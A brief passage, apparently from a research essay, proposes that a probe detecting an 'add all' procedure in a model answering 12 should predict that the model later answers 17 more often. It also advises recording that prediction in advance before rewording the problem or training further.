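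Finally, researchers can use the reading to predict later behavior, as the studies of readiness did. If a probe that identifies procedures finds a trace of "add all" when a model answers 12, that model should later answer 17 more often than models that answered 12 without the trace. The researchers should record that prediction before they reword the problem or train the model further.
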